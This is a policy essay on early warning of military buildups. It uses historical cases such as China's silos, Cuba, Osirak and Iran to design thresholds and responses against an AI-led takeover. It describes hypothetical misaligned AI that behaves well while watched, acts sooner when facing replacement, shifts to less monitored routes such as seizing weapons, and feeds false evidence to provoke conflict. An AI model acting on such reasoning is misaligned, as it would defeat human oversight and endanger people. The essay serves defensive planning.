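China began building three fields of missile silos in its northern deserts in March 2020, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The fields have 120, 110 and 90 silos. Several non-governmental groups, including the Federation of American Scientists, revealed them in 2021 using commercial satellite images. American intelligence agencies may have known sooner.

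Counting silos doesn't show how many contain missiles. In 2025 the Pentagon said China had probably loaded more than 100 silos. Kristensen and colleagues checked images from several satellite companies and saw no widespread loading, although they accept that they could have missed it. In the spring of 2024 they saw covers over more than 30 silos. The covers were too low for loading missiles, so China was probably repairing the silo lids. US intelligence had reported that the lids did not work properly.

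Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 620 warheads. American forecasts have missed in both directions.

| Forecast made in | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | More than 800 warheads by 1994 | Still only in the low 200s in 2020, by the Pentagon's estimate |
| 1999 | More than 460 by 2020 | Low 200s in 2020 |
| 2020 | At least double by 2030 | More than 400 by 2022 |
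| 2021 | 700 by 2027 and up to 1,000 by 2030 | About 620 in 2026 |
| 2022 | About 1,500 by 2035 | The Pentagon dropped this forecast from later reports |

General Anthony Cotton, who then commanded US nuclear forces, said in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate" (Schneider 2026, *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*). China did outpace the 2020 forecast, but not those from 1984 and 1999.

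The stockpile roughly tripled between 2020 and 2024, doubling about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would have passed 3,000 warheads by 2030. Growth slowed sharply after 2024, however, and the Pentagon still expects only about 1,000 by 2030. An analyst who calculated warning time from the 2020–2024 growth rate would have badly underestimated it.

The purpose is also in dispute. The Pentagon thinks China wants to be able to launch its missiles on warning of an attack. Kristensen and colleagues reply that the silos could equally be meant to protect its ability to retaliate. China says it keeps its arsenal at the minimum it needs, but does not define that minimum. It is also building two reactors that it insists are for civilian use. By some estimates, they could produce 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, about 41 significant quantities.

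No treaty limits the number of Chinese warheads or silos. The United States could protest, negotiate or build more weapons of its own. It couldn't bomb the silos without starting a war with a nuclear power.

### Cuba, Iraq and Syria

An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade eight days later, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

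Kennedy acted on poor intelligence. In September the CIA had judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to send such missiles. In October it estimated that there were about 10,000 Soviet troops on the island, when there were about 42,000, and it didn't know that they had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. Several of Kennedy's advisers wanted to invade. Given how much Kennedy and his advisers didn't know, it was fortunate that the blockade left time to negotiate.

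Israel had much longer to decide what to do about Osirak, a reactor that Iraq agreed to buy from France in 1975. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981, before it was fueled. Experts still disagree about how much it would have helped Iraq make bombs, since French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been on site. Iraq responded by putting more effort into secret enrichment, including the machines that inspectors later failed to notice at Tuwaitha, the complex where Osirak had stood.

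Israel and the United States had much the same evidence about Syria's reactor but drew different conclusions. In early 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside the building and shared them with the United States. The CIA was confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that it was part of a weapons programme, because the agency couldn't find a plant for extracting plutonium. President Bush decided not to bomb the reactor. Israel bombed it that September and said nothing publicly, which made it easier for Syria to avoid retaliating.

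### Iran since June 2025

The IAEA's board found on 12 June 2025 that Iran was not complying with its inspection agreement. Israel attacked the next day, when inspectors had been due to visit the newly declared plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Both countries attacked again on 28 February 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. A memorandum ended that war in June. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reported that the draft would also waive sanctions but not permanently end them.

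The Iranian nuclear question is still open in December 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that inspectors had verified nearly all of Iran's 60% enriched uranium before the bombing began but no longer know where it is. It would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but have had no access to other sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

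Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that in November the IAEA again noted regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where it thinks Iran keeps much of this uranium. President Trump said the same month that the United States didn't need a deal. In RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, Iran's security chief repeats that Iran will not send the uranium abroad.

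Iran may now need longer to make a bomb than it did before the strikes, but outsiders can no longer calculate how long. A government that bombed a suspicious robot factory might have the same problem if the robots survived but the monitoring cameras didn't.

### What differed

More warning did not make governments more likely to use force.

| Case | Good public or official evidence | Later event | Time between them |
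|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Early 1933 | War begins, September 1939 | More than 6 years |
| North Korea | February 1993 | First nuclear test, October 2006 | More than 13 years |
| China's islands | May 2014 | Images show guns on all seven, late 2016 | About 2.5 years |
| China's silos | Mid-2021 | Pentagon reports more than 100 loaded, December 2025 | About 4.5 years |
| Cuba | 14 October 1962 | Blockade announced, 22 October | 8 days |
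| Osirak | 1975 | Israel bombs it, June 1981 | More than 5 years |
| Syria | Early 2007 | Israel bombs the reactor, September 2007 | About 6 months |
| Iran | 2002 | Israel and the United States attack, June 2025 | About 23 years |

Osirak and the Syrian reactor were each a single building that Israel could destroy in one raid. Israel also had to strike before each reactor started running, because bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive material. Israel expected little retaliation, since Iraq was already fighting Iran and Syria could pretend that nothing important had happened.

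Those conditions don't explain every case. Yongbyon was also one site with an obvious deadline, but the United States did not attack it. Kennedy blockaded Cuba even though the Soviet Union could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. He had publicly warned the Soviet Union in September against putting offensive missiles there, so ignoring them would have made him look weak. The blockade was also less dangerous than an invasion.

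These eight cases do not show that governments stop half of all buildups. Even if they were a random sample, four out of eight would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%. They are not a random sample, because they are all famous and quiet successes tend to be less well known. For example, American pressure helped end Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme in 1988 without military force or a public crisis. The count also depends on how one classifies the freeze in North Korea and the strikes on Iran.

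### Why governments waited

China built its seven armed islands gradually. Each load of sand made only a small difference, and none was worth a war. An AI-led industry could grow the same way. If a robot maker asks 24 times to expand its factory by 10% and officials approve every request, the factory will become almost ten times as large, but officials who compare each request only with the previous one will never see a big change.

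Officials can justify waiting when they are unsure what a buildup is for. German airliners, Chinese runways and Syria's reactor all had possible peaceful uses, and so would most of an AI-led industry.

Acting first has a definite cost, while the harm from waiting is uncertain. Suppose closing an industry for a year would cost $200 billion in lost output, and officials see a 5% chance that it is hostile. On a simple calculation, closing it is worthwhile if that would prevent at least $4 trillion of harm in the case where it is hostile. If they think the chance is one in 10,000, the threshold rises to $2,000 trillion, more than 15 times the world's annual output. A takeover could do even more harm, but the officials would spend most of their time arguing about the probability.

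The cost of closing the industry also grows with the threat. If the industry doubles every year, waiting three years to close it would raise the cost to $1.6 trillion a year. North Korea's neighbours faced a similar problem, because every new weapon the country built made attacking it more dangerous.

Divided responsibility makes delay easier. Purves describes how the head of the Foreign Office built his own network of informants in Germany, and how his department's estimates began to differ from the Air Ministry's in 1934. The IAEA's rules required its board to refer the June 2025 finding on Iran to the UN Security Council. In the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), France, Germany, Britain and the United States explained that the board waited 15 months to give Iran more chances to cooperate. Responsibility for an AI-led industry might fall to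 safety regulators, competition authorities, defence ministries and several foreign governments, and each could reasonably expect another to act first.

The lack of an agreed limit on silos helped China, since nobody could accuse it of exceeding one. But Germany and North Korea broke clear limits. Germany was allowed no military aircraft, and Britain and France had not settled what they would do if it built them.

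### When the observers also profit

Britain did not stop Germany from building up its air force, and America did not stop China from building islands, even though Britain gained little and America gained nothing from these buildups. An AI-led industry would be much harder to oppose because it would provide cheap goods, tax revenue and dividends. The officials judging the threat might have pensions invested in the industry and use its AI systems at work.

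Voters can punish a government for the cost of acting even against a foreign enemy. The war with Iran raised consumer prices, and the Arms Control Association reports that Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for his party's losses in the 2026 midterm elections. A government that closed automated factories would probably raise prices too, and if the closure worked, voters would not see the takeover it prevented.

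Governments have one advantage over Kennedy or Israel, which is that most of an AI-led industry would be on their own territory. They could send inspectors, withdraw a permit or cut off the electricity without fighting a foreign army. Early on, this would be far easier than bombing Yongbyon. It gets harder as the factories start to generate their own power, the public comes to depend on them, and their robots become able to resist.

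### Whether warning signs would lead to action

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, expects some warning signs of an AI takeover but doubts that they would let people stop it early. He compares a takeover to a civil war or revolution, which also has warning signs, but in which people start fighting quickly once they see a chance to join together and win. In his scenario, hostile AI systems mostly behave themselves while people deploy more of them, and the world goes on using AI despite scattered incidents.

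The AI systems would eventually need a headquarters where they could safely run servers and factories. Karnofsky suggests they could recruit a person to buy the property, so that it would officially belong to a human. People might later realise that the AI systems there wanted autonomy and had done some unethical things, but still not know how large the threat was. By then they might hesitate to attack, as governments hesitate to attack many small countries. The United States hesitated to attack North Korea in 1994, when North Korea had at most one or two nuclear bombs.

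Karnofsky assumes that AI systems everywhere coordinate against people, so his argument doesn't show how likely a revolt is. But if they did coordinate, his comparison might be too optimistic. Human rebels have to find and trust one another, which gives informers a chance to expose them. Copies of the same AI model might not have that problem.

A more hopeful view is that people ignore forecasts but respond to visible harm. Doctors linked the drug thalidomide to birth defects in late 1961, and the US Congress passed much stricter drug laws within a year. On this view, a serious AI incident could overcome years of hesitation.

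Events in 2026 give this view some support. OpenAI paused work on its own models, although it was responding to a measured danger rather than visible harm, and it could act alone. The US government also tightened its chip export rules in November, about three years after the largest alleged smuggling scheme began.

Neither of this year's responses to particular AI dangers slowed the wider buildup. The big technology companies kept increasing their spending on buildings and equipment, the White House told agencies to adopt new AI models faster, and the Pentagon asked for far more money for uncrewed systems.

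Responding to incidents could also give officials false reassurance. The AI systems that cause visible trouble are likely to be the careless or impatient ones. If developers withdraw only those, incidents will become rarer even if some of the remaining systems are hostile and better at waiting. Officials might then take the drop in incidents as a reason to approve the next factory.

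## Choosing thresholds and agreeing responses in advance

Officials could act sooner if they agreed in advance on a **threshold**, a measured level at which an investigation or response begins, and on who acts when an indicator crosses it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts works this way.

### Ten indicators

| Route | Indicator | Who could measure it now | Likely delay | Main false alarm | First action |
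|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | Most weapons that depend on one AI model | Defence ministry's buyers | Months for a first count | A planned move to common software | Stop buying weapons that run on that model |
| Seizure | Share of weapons people can stop without the AI's software | Units that operate them | Time since the last drill | Broken radios | Repair, repeat the drill, then ground the type |
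| Seizure | Unexplained logins and code changes in design networks | Contractors' security teams | 122 days (median for espionage) | An engineer's undocumented fix | Isolate the network and audit the weapons |
| Seizure | Weapons that ignore orders, against the normal daily rate | Units that operate them | Minutes to hours | A faulty update or enemy jamming | Stop the type and guard its depots |
| Buildup | Robots that one AI model can control | Robot makers and owners | One to three months | Double counting | Inspect and freeze expansion |
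| Buildup | Reducers and roller screws bought, against robots declared | Component makers | One to three months | Spare parts | Ask to see the spares |
| Both | AI chips delivered, against chips declared | Chip makers and cloud companies | Three to six months | Chips in storage | Count the chips on site |
| Buildup | Electricity used in a month, against the declared amount | The utility | About a month | Tests of new equipment | Ask, then measure the heat |
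| Buildup | Cleared land, substations and cooling units | Satellite companies | Days to weeks | An ordinary warehouse | Check the permit and buy sharper images |
| Buildup | Time a site keeps running after people try to shut it down | Inspectors, if the owner agrees | Time since the last drill | Backup power for safety equipment | Freeze expansion until shutdown works |

Only the 122-day delay comes from measured cases. The others are rough guesses that an agency should replace with figures from a trial run. Most of the people in the third column have no duty to report to a warning agency, so some indicators would currently never reach it.

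### How false alarms trade against time

Suppose 100 robot-making zones declare their output, and an agency compares each zone's figure with the number of reducers it bought. In honest zones the two figures typically differ by 5%, because of spares and late deliveries. A hostile zone keeps its declared output steady while its hidden output doubles every nine months.

| Investigate when the gap exceeds | False alarms per month from 100 honest zones | Extra time before hidden output reaches this level |
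|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | – |
| 10% | 2.3 | 9 months |
| 15% | 0.1 | 14 months |

Moving the threshold from 5% to 10% spares the agency about 14 false alarms a month but shortens the warning by nine months. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what response an alarm triggers. Sending 16 letters a month to ask for explanations would be a small burden, but 16 shutdowns a month would wreck the industry, and officials would soon stop obeying the rule. So it makes sense to have several thresholds, with low ones for mild responses and high ones for disruptive responses.

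A fixed threshold, like the troop numbers in the Vienna Document, also lets a cheat plan to stay below it. An agency can publish the threshold and still inspect some zones below it at random. It should also count all the zones that one AI model runs together, or the AI could keep each one just under the threshold.

### A worked example: a zone that makes robots

A government is licensing a zone where AI-run factories make general-purpose robots. It estimates that 200,000 of them could defend the zone against the army, so this is M, the capacity at which resistance fails. The robot stock doubles every nine months, in line with Binder's estimate for an automated economy that never stops. Officials expect these delays:

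- two months to count the robots and report the figure
- one month to inspect
- four months to decide
- two months to act.

The total is nine months. The stock of robots would double in that time, so the government might set the threshold at 100,000 robots, but that would leave no margin for error in its figures. It therefore makes three corrections.

1. The doubling time could fall to six months as the factories improve. In nine months the stock would then grow by a factor of 2^(9/6), or 2.8, which lowers the threshold to about 70,700.
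2. The count could miss half the robots, which lowers it to about 35,400.
3. The army could be weaker than it thinks, so that M is really 100,000. This lowers it to about 17,700.

The government rounds down to 17,500. If everything goes wrong together, there are really 35,000 robots when the count reaches that number, and the warning-time formula gives

W = 6 × log2(100,000/35,000) = 9.1 months

This is just longer than the nine months officials need. If none of the three fears comes true, the same threshold leaves almost 32 months.

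A zone that starts with 5,000 robots will reach the threshold of 17,500 in about 16 months just by growing as planned, so crossing it is no evidence that the zone's AI is hostile. The threshold triggers an inspection because the zone is by then so big that misjudging it would be too dangerous. Officials can book the inspectors more than a year ahead.

The threshold has to be lower if officials decide slowly. It would have to be about 7,000 robots if they needed a year instead of four months, and it could rise to 25,000 if they could decide in one month. Robot makers who want to grow therefore have a good reason to lobby for a regulator that decides quickly.

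The government could also make expansion stop automatically at the threshold until officials decide whether to let it resume. Their deliberations would then delay the owners without using up warning time, provided that the AI obeyed the freeze and no other factory had gone undetected.

### Five responses and who orders them

| Response | Who could order it | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
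| Question the owner | The regulator's staff | Yes |
| Inspect the site | The regulator, under the zone's licence | Yes, except for any trade secrets that leak |
| Freeze expansion | The regulator's head, with a court review afterwards | Mostly, but the owner loses the growth |
| Cut the power | A minister, through the grid operator and staff on site | Partly, because some equipment won't survive a sudden stop |
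| Disable the machines by force | The head of government, through the police or army | No |

A government should write these powers into the licence before the zone has any robots. A company that needs permission to build will accept terms that it might fight in court ten years later.

A measurement can trigger the first three steps automatically, since a mistake would cost mainly money. Automatic destruction would be reckless because a person, or an AI trying to get rid of a rival's factories, could trigger it with a faked reading.

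Taking the steps one at a time can give the AI warning, because a letter to the owner alerts it too. If the AI already has enough strength in the zone to fight, officials may have to inspect and cut the power on the same day. If the AI seizes existing weapons instead, there may be no time to go through the steps. The officer at a depot needs to already have permission to disable drones that start ignoring orders, without waiting for a minister's approval.

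### An AI can choose the less watched route

Better monitoring of factories could lead an AI to seize weapons instead. Attackers have switched targets before. *Metal detectors and security screenings*, a page on the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions site, describes a meta-analysis which found that attacks other than hijackings increased after airports tightened security. Four of the five studies in the meta-analysis used data from 1968 to 1988, so the finding may not apply well to airports today.

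The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a way to think about what an AI would do. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, compares the AI's favourite takeover plan with the best thing it could do without a takeover. Five factors decide which is more attractive:

- how satisfied the AI is with the peaceful option
- how much it wants what a takeover would bring
- how much it dislikes the things it would have to do along the way
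- how likely it thinks success is
- how bad it would find a failed attempt.

These can go into a simple formula. Let V be the value to the AI of a successful takeover, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the steps. Let F be the value of a failed one, B the value of the best peaceful option and p the chance of success. An attempt looks worthwhile when

p × V + (1 − p) × F > B

which means that p must be greater than (B − F)/(V − F).

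If V is 100, B is 60 and F is 0, the AI needs a 60% chance of success. If failure is much worse for it, with F at −100, it needs 80%. But if people are about to replace the AI, B might fall to 10, and with F at 0 a chance of just over 10% would be enough. A freeze or a shutdown order could lower B in the same way, which is another reason to set thresholds low, so that officials confront the AI while its chance of winning is still tiny.

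Now suppose the AI will act only if it has at least a 60% chance of success, and it expects a 70% chance by building and 65% by seizing. The government spends its whole budget on watching factories, which cuts the chance by building to 20%. The AI seizes weapons instead, so the government has reduced the AI's best chance by only five points. Dividing the budget so that both chances fell to 50% would have deterred the AI.

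Game theorists have studied this problem for terrorist attacks. Powell's *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (2009) shows that a defender who has to commit resources first should make the attacker's best option as poor as possible. In the model in *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (2018), the attacker ends up indifferent between the targets it might choose. For a warning system, this means spending the next dollar on whichever route gives the AI the better chance, until seizing weapons and building industry are equally likely to succeed. The budgets needn't be equal, because an army might lower the odds of a seizure cheaply by buying from different software suppliers, whereas counting robots in thousands of factories would cost far more.

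Some measures work against both routes. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, considers a defender who can pay both for guards at particular sites and for border defence or intelligence, which protect every site. Tracking chips and rehearsing data centre shutdowns are the nearest equivalents to those broader protections, because an AI needs computers whichever route it takes. They would also help against an AI that combined both routes, for example by building robots to hold the depots it planned to seize.

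Carlsmith's other points give some hints about which route an AI would prefer, but they conflict. A buildup takes years, so an AI that doesn't care about outcomes that far ahead would lean towards seizing existing weapons, as would one that expected to be replaced soon. But training may have made an AI reluctant to hack or kill, and a buildup lets it put off such acts until the end. A war could also ruin what the AI hoped to gain, which Carlsmith compares to wanting a flourishing kingdom when the only way to take it is to bomb it flat.

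Nobody can measure these chances, and the framework assumes that the AI could fail. In a later essay, Carlsmith points out that an AI that could easily take over by many paths need not worry about failure and can choose a path that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. Dividing effort well between two routes would achieve little against such an AI, so the thresholds have to stop an AI from becoming that strong.

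### What governments and companies have proposed

The United States and China say they have agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and left chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Both governments announced the agreement within a week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements. The White House refers to "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council refers to AI incidents.

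Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree* that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The memorandum could matter more for a seizure, because a government whose drones had just attacked someone would need to explain quickly that it hadn't ordered the attack.

In November, Bessent said talks in Shenzhen would also cover sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The leaders then agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without specifically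 defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

A channel for incidents suits the seizure route better than the buildup route, because a drone revolt is plainly an incident. A robot stock that doubles on schedule doesn't count as one, and neither government has announced a stock size at which it would have to use the channel.

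Three bills before the US Congress would go further at home. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Its sponsors promise incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

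The SAFE AI Act comes closest to limiting anything physical, because it would let officials require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to developing frontier models. Those inputs could include chips and perhaps electricity, but the provision applies to developing models, so it might not cover a factory that uses a finished model. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, by which time the robot stock in the worked example would have quadrupled.

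Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", with developers demonstrating adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. They suggest perplexity as the measure, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is the same as in a choice among ten equally likely words. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way "of saying there are no limits".

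The proposal at least includes a numerical limit, which the US-China channel lacks. But a model's perplexity is the same whether it controls ten robots or ten million. A limit on perplexity might keep an AI from becoming clever enough to plan a takeover, but it would not limit the force available to an AI that already was. None of these proposals sets a threshold for robots, factories or autonomous weapons.

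### Deterrence by sabotage

A government can use few of the five responses when the suspicious industry is in another country. It can ask questions, and inspect if a treaty allows it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that it can also threaten sabotage. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that tries to gain dominance through AI should expect rivals to sabotage the project, because they would be in danger whether that state kept or lost control of its AI.

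The attacks would start with espionage and covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run so that the model performs poorly. States could then move on to open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, and finally to bombing data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that owners can't easily escape the threat by building underground, since construction would take three to five times as long and would still leave the project exposed to insiders and hackers.

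"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that voluntary agreements to stop at a danger threshold are unlikely to hold, because armies want many of the abilities that would trigger the pause and each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. It argues that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the scheme is stable only if states can see one another's projects clearly and carry out the sabotage. A state that sees too little might miss a dangerous project or bomb a data centre that was only running chatbots. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that covert sabotage may stop working as security improves. States could then threaten one another only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

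Detection is even harder when the danger is a misaligned AI, because a rival's spies would have to discover from abroad that the AI running an industry was hostile when the country's own government believed it was loyal. The threat of sabotage might still do some good by giving a government reason to check its own AI more carefully and to let foreign inspectors watch. It might do harm if an AI fed one country false evidence about the other, as in *AI 2027*, and provoked the attack.

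Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect sites and report only whether each site complies, which would protect trade secrets. That might suit two governments that distrust each other, but the monitoring could be compromised. They also mention a joint off-switch. People in both countries would have to agree beforehand on when to use it, which for a robot industry means setting a maximum number of robots.
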